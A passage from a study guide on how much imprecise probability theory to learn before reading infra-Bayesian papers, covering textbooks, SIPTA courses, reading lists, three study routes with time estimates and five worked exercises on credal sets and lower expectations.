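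| Set of environments | Environment | Button 1 | Button 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first set | A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| first set | B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| second set | C | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| second set | D | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both sets generate the same law, with ranges of 0.3 to 0.6 for button 1 and 0.2 to 0.5 for button 2. Maximin selects button 1 for both sets. Maximality rules out button 2 in the first set, where button 1 is always better, but allows both buttons in the second. Applying maximality or E-admissibility to an infra-Bayesian problem therefore requires the original set of environments, not just the law.

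## What to study, in what order, and whether to study it first

A crisp infradistribution is a credal set, and learning to compute with credal sets takes practice. Statisticians have been writing textbooks and exercises about them for more than thirty years. Nobody needs all of this material to read an infra-Bayesian paper. How much to study first depends on which papers the reader wants to understand and what mathematics they already know.

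### Books and surveys

The field's professional society is SIPTA, the Society for Imprecise Probabilities: Theories and Applications. SIPTA's *Documentation* lists three historical reference works. Kurt Weichselberger's is in German and Vladimir Kuznetsov's is in Russian, although SIPTA provides a free copy of Kuznetsov's and is helping to translate it. The only one in English is Walley's 1991 book, which is out of print. It is still the best place to find out why an axiom takes the form it does, because Walley argues for each one at length. But it has about 700 pages, and much of it concerns statistical problems that never come up in infra-Bayesian papers.

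In 2014 SIPTA members published *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities*, edited by Thomas Augustin, Frank Coolen, Gert de Cooman and Matthias Troffaes, because the field lacked an accessible overview. Different specialists wrote the chapters, so readers can easily read only a few. Troffaes and de Cooman's *Lower Previsions*, from the same year, is more demanding. It gives full proofs for infinite outcome spaces but uses finitely additive probabilities, so its theorems don't automatically carry over to infra-Bayesian theory.

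Two shorter texts are free. Miranda's survey condenses Walley's theory into one article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2019, covers the motivations and the philosophical objections with little mathematics.

| Text | Where to start | Background needed | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walley (1991) | chapters 2 and 3: coherence, natural extension, envelope theorem | probability, and some functional analysis for the proofs | libraries |
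| Augustin and co-editors (2014) | chapters 1 and 2: acceptable gambles, lower previsions | probability and linear algebra | libraries or purchase |
| Troffaes and de Cooman (2014) | chapter 4 on lower previsions, then chapter 8 on duality | topology and functional analysis | libraries or purchase |
| Miranda's survey | everything before conditional previsions | probability and convex sets | free |
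| Stanford Encyclopedia | the main entry, then the historical appendix | very little | free |

After chapters 1 and 2 of the Augustin volume, chapter 8 on decisions and chapter 11 on stochastic processes are the most useful for an infra-Bayesian reader. Chapter 12, on financial risk, covers convex previsions, a precursor of infra-Bayesian offsets.

Even specialists rarely teach any of these books in full. NC State's *Imprecise probability books*, the book list for a graduate course, includes all three, but the course doesn't require or fully cover any of them. The list also includes an open-access alternative, *Uncertainty in Engineering* (2022), by Aslett and colleagues.

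### Courses and communities

SIPTA runs a school every two years, and its documentation links to slides, and often videos, from past lectures. Someone studying alone should look for the lectures with exercises. Montes's 2020 introduction has exercises and solutions, and Troffaes's 2024 lecture on decisions has computational notebooks. Cozman's 2022 lecture covers Markov decision processes with imprecise probabilities, which is the listed topic closest to infra-Bayesian planning.

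The most recent school was in Munich in July 2026, where Quaeghebeur taught the foundations in one day. The timetable has about five and a half hours of teaching, with nearly two on ordinary probability and its limitations and most of the rest on probability intervals, credal sets, acceptable gambles and lower expectations. Students draw the sets on triangular worksheets, which makes it hard for them to overlook what they haven't understood.

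One of the early exercises is a good test of whether a reader is ready. A gamble on a football match pays −1 for a win, −4 for a draw and 4 for a loss. Is there a distribution that gives "draw or loss" a probability of 0.4 and the gamble an expected value of 0? The first condition means a win has probability 0.6. The second then requires a loss to be 0.15 more probable than a draw, so a draw has probability 0.125 and a loss 0.275. A reader who finds this difficult should spend a few hours on ordinary probability before going further.

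SIPTA also holds free online seminars about once a month and puts the recordings on YouTube. Suilen's May 2026 talk on robust POMDPs is a good companion to Gelb's post on supra-POMDPs. The society's ISIPTA conferences have taken place every two years since 1999. Tutorials from several of them are still available, including Miranda's on lower previsions and de Cooman's on their betting interpretation.

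Infra-Bayesianism has plenty of written material but less regular teaching. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of forum posts, includes a beginners' video series from 2022, Kosoy's video lectures from 2024 and the January 2025 announcement of an online course in learning theory. Kosoy also planned a mentorship programme that year, but later added to *Gauging interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda mentorship* that it would not go ahead for lack of funding, and pointed applicants to an existing fellowship. A learner who gets stuck may therefore find it easier to get help with credal sets than with infradistributions.

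### Reasons to begin with the older theory

Credal sets, lower expectations, the envelope theorem, marginal extension and rectangular robust MDPs all appear in both literatures. The older texts usually introduce them with examples that have two or three outcomes, so a reader can check every number. By contrast, Diffractor and Vanessa warned in 2020 that readers of their sequence would have to learn "a tower of novel concepts that build on each other". They now advise beginners to start elsewhere because the notation is obsolete and the posts weren't designed for teaching, though some of the results appear nowhere else.

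The LessWrong index lists at least seven explanations of infra-Bayesianism posted between January 2021 and September 2023, as well as a $500 contest for an explanation in the language of game theory. One of the seven, *An elementary introduction to infra-Bayesianism* (2023), is written at the level of a high-school probability class and has simple exercises, but its author posted it with the answer sheet unfinished. These efforts are good evidence that the original posts are difficult, but weaker evidence that readers needed imprecise probability, since the contest was for a game-theory explanation and some readers may have lacked background in functional analysis or reinforcement learning.

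Proofs offer a more direct comparison. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022) is a problem sheet by Appel, which Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen expanded. Appel wrote it because readers had found the posts formidable, and because people who only read about the theory don't learn to prove things with it. The problems lead up to the duality theorem for infradistributions. One commenter posted solutions that go roughly like this:

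1. Find the point of a closed convex set nearest to a point outside it, and use the two points to build a separating hyperplane.
2. Use such hyperplanes to show that a continuous concave function is the lowest of the affine functions above it.
3. Show that if the function is monotone, so are these affine functions, which means that their measures have no negative weights.

The commenter notices only at the end that the result describes worst-case selection. A reader who knew the envelope theorem would have started with that interpretation and recognised the main steps. Still, the commenter's solutions don't rely on the older theory, so a reader comfortable with analysis can manage without it. Another commenter worried that people new to proofs would get stuck, or would think they had proved something when they hadn't. A course on lower previsions wouldn't necessarily solve that problem.

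The best testimony for studying the older theory comes from Cole Wyeth's *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* (2025). Wyeth was working on semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1. They arise in a theory of ideal agents whose observations come from computer programs, because a program may stop producing output. Suppose an agent has received a total reward of 3 and the program continues with probability 0.8. Wyeth's preferred value function treats the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent keeps the 3 and receives nothing more.

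If rewards are never negative and can always be 0, earning nothing more is also the worst possible continuation. The missing probability therefore goes to the worst case, like the bettor's spare 0.2 in the earlier sections, and the value is a Choquet integral. Wyeth spent months inventing and studying this integral, and proving special cases of results some 70 years old, before learning that it already existed. A few hours with a chapter on capacities might have saved much of that time. Kosoy and Appel also developed their update rule before learning that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published it in 1993.

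Wyeth's case is mainly relevant to people who want to prove new theorems, because someone who only wants to follow an existing paper doesn't risk rediscovering anything. Even after making the connection to imprecise probability, Wyeth reported still not understanding Kosoy's framework and notation very well, so knowing the older objects was not enough.

### Reasons to begin with infra-Bayesian texts

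Kosoy recommends quite different preparation. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) is for people who want to contribute to the wider research programme that includes infra-Bayesianism. Among its recommendations are:

- Kreyszig's introduction to functional analysis, especially chapters 1 to 4;
- Durrett's *Probability*, especially chapters 4 to 6;
- the first three chapters of a handbook on Markov decision processes;
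- Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, especially parts II, III, V and VIII;
- several papers on regret in reinforcement learning.

The list has a heading for robust and infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, but no textbook on imprecise probability. The omission doesn't show that Kosoy considers the older theory useless, since Kosoy called the list flawed, admitted not having read every entry in full and asked for better suggestions. But Kosoy has kept the list more or less up to date and still uses it with students, so it is good evidence about which other subjects they need.

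Gelb's sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, makes a similar choice. The second of its five parts summarises reinforcement learning, and the third generalises those ideas using credal sets. Gelb defines a credal set from scratch, with intervals of probabilities as examples, so a reader can start there without knowing Walley's work. Kosoy and Appel had read little of the older literature when they built the theory, so mastering it first is not essential. But they were experienced researchers, and their approach may not work for a beginner.

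Much of Walley's book would also go unused, because infra-Bayesian texts rarely need the betting argument, finitely additive probabilities, conglomerability, epistemic irrelevance or near-ignorance priors. The older theory doesn't cover regret either, and readers of the bandit papers need to understand regret more than coherence.

After weeks of practice with the generalised Bayes rule, a student may keep using it out of habit when reading infra-Bayesian papers, where the update rule is different. One worked example is enough to correct this, but only if the student knows that the two rules differ.

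No study compares people who learned imprecise probability before infra-Bayesianism with people who didn't. The evidence consists of reading lists, course designs and a few personal accounts, mostly by people who were already good at mathematics. It doesn't show that everyone should study imprecise probability first. But the concepts the two theories share can be studied in a few days, and most of the material that infra-Bayesians ignore comes later in the textbooks. Most readers are therefore probably better off spending a few days on imprecise probability first than reading a whole textbook or skipping the subject.

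### Three routes

| Route | Estimated time | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| a whole textbook, then Gelb's sequence | 120 to 170 hours | people who want to do research on updating, independence or the foundations |
| Gelb's sequence straight away | 20 to 30 hours | people who already know reinforcement learning theory and can read proofs |
| a short selection, then Gelb's sequence | 35 to 50 hours | most other readers with university mathematics |

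These times are rough estimates. At five pages an hour, Walley's book would take about 140 hours. LessWrong's reading times for Gelb's five main posts add up to 79 minutes, but they are calculated for ordinary prose. Multiplying by fifteen to allow for the mathematics gives about 20 hours. By the same method, the first three posts of the 2020 sequence and their proofs would take nearly 60 hours, so a beginner should read them only for results that Gelb leaves out.

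The first route makes sense if learning the older theory is part of the goal. For example, a researcher who hopes to invent a new update rule needs to know the existing rules and the objections that defeated them. A reader who mainly wants to understand an agent's guarantees would spend weeks on questions irrelevant to that goal.

The second route is the quickest way to see why anyone wants the theory, because *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first part of Gelb's sequence, needs almost no mathematics. The main risk is that readers who take this route will accept the definitions without being able to calculate anything. They should make up a three-outcome example for each new definition, and turn to an older text when they can't.

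The third route follows Kosoy's advice on AXRP that convex sets of distributions are enough for the basic intuition. It covers those sets properly and leaves the rest until a paper requires it.

### Readings for the short selection

| Reading | What to get from it | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Quaeghebeur's Munich slides, from probability intervals to the end | drawing credal sets and finding lower expectations | 5 |
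| Miranda's survey, up to conditional previsions | coherence, natural extension and the envelope theorem | 4 |
| Troffaes's *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* | maximin and its rivals | 2 |
| the Stanford Encyclopedia on dilation and belief inertia | what goes wrong when every distribution is conditioned | 1 |
| "Motivating Sa-Measures" in Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction | why updating needs offsets | 1 |
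| the opening of Grand-Clément's notes on robust MDPs | the Bellman equation and rectangularity | 3 |

This comes to 16 hours. The reader can then begin Gelb's sequence, followed by *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* if they want to prove the duality theorem themselves. Someone who only wants to read the robust bandit papers can skip the last three readings and study linear bandits in part V of Lattimore and Szepesvári's book instead.

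Five exercises test whether the selection has done its job. They need only pencil and paper.

1. Outcomes a, b and c have lower probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Do these avoid sure loss? What are the lower and upper expectations of a gamble that pays 6, 2 and 0?
2. With two outcomes, 0 and 1, let h(f) = min(f(0), 0.4f(0) + 0.6f(1)), and let k(f) = min(f(0) + 0.1, 0.4f(0) + 0.6f(1)). Which of the two is the lower expectation of a credal set, and what is the set?
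3. Quaeghebeur's course begins with a cheap blood test that can't distinguish group A from group B. Out of eight people, five are A or B, one is AB and two are O. Treatment 1 has an effectiveness of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 for groups A, B, AB and O, and treatment 2 has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. If these frequencies are the probabilities for the next patient, which treatment does maximin choose? Can a fair coin help?
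4. A credal set consists of p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), q = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and their mixtures, where the numbers are the probabilities of x, y and z. An agent will receive 1 if z happens. Otherwise it will hear "not z" and choose between a bet on x and a bet on y, each of which pays 1 if it wins. Which bet does the maximin plan include? What are the bets worth after conditioning every distribution, and after the infra-Bayesian update?
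5. The chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7 on each of two days. An agent receives 1 if the first day is wet and 1 if the second day is dry. What total can it expect in the worst case if both days have the same unknown chance of rain? What if the chance can change overnight? Which answer does the robust Bellman equation give when the state records only the day?

The answers are:

1. They avoid sure loss, because they add up to 0.7. The worst case puts the spare 0.3 on c, so the lower expectation is 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.4. Putting the 0.3 on a gives an upper expectation of 3.2. As a check, six bets on a and two on b cost 1.4 and pay exactly what the gamble pays.
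2. Only h is, and its credal set contains every distribution that gives outcome 1 a probability from 0 to 0.6. Under k, a gamble that pays 1 on outcome 1 and nothing on outcome 0 is worth 0.1. Doubling its payoff leaves the value at 0.1, so k is not positively homogeneous.
3. If group A has probability a, between 0 and 5/8, treatment 1 has an expected effectiveness of 0.4875 − 0.1a and treatment 2 has 0.425 + 0.1a. Both have a lower expectation of 0.425, so maximin is indifferent between them. Choosing by a fair coin, independent of the blood group, gives about 0.456 whatever a is, so maximin prefers the coin.
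4. With the bet on x, the whole plan is worth 0.8 under p and 0.7 under q. With the bet on y, it is worth 0.4 and 0.9. The maximin plan therefore includes the bet on x. After conditioning, each bet is worth 0.25 in the worst case, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. In the infra-Bayesian update, the normalising number P is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The bet on x is worth (0.7 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.625 and the bet on y is worth (0.4 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.25.
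5. If both days have the same chance p, the total is p + (1 − p) = 1 for every p. If the chance can change, the worst case is 0.3 on the first day and 0.7 on the second, which gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The Bellman equation gives 0.6 because it takes a separate minimum at each step.

### When to go back and when to stop

A mistake in one of these exercises usually shows which reading to revisit, so there's no need to start again. A reader who struggles with the first two can return to Miranda's survey, and one who struggles with the fourth can work through Diffractor and Vanessa's coin example on paper.

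Some gaps in preparation appear only once a reader has started on infra-Bayesian papers. The reader may treat an offset as extra probability, or expect the lower expectation of a sum to equal the sum of the lower expectations. They may be able to repeat the definition of a causal law but not write down the credal set it gives for one simple policy. A reader inventing a name for a worst-case integral or an update rule should search the older literature before trying to prove anything about it.

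Too much preparation is harder to notice than too little because it feels like progress. One sign is comparing rules for events of probability zero before reading any infra-Bayesian definitions. Another is being able to explain epistemic irrelevance but not regret. A reader who can solve the five exercises without notes is prepared enough to start Gelb's sequence. If they get stuck after that, they are at least as likely to be missing reinforcement learning or functional analysis as imprecise probability.
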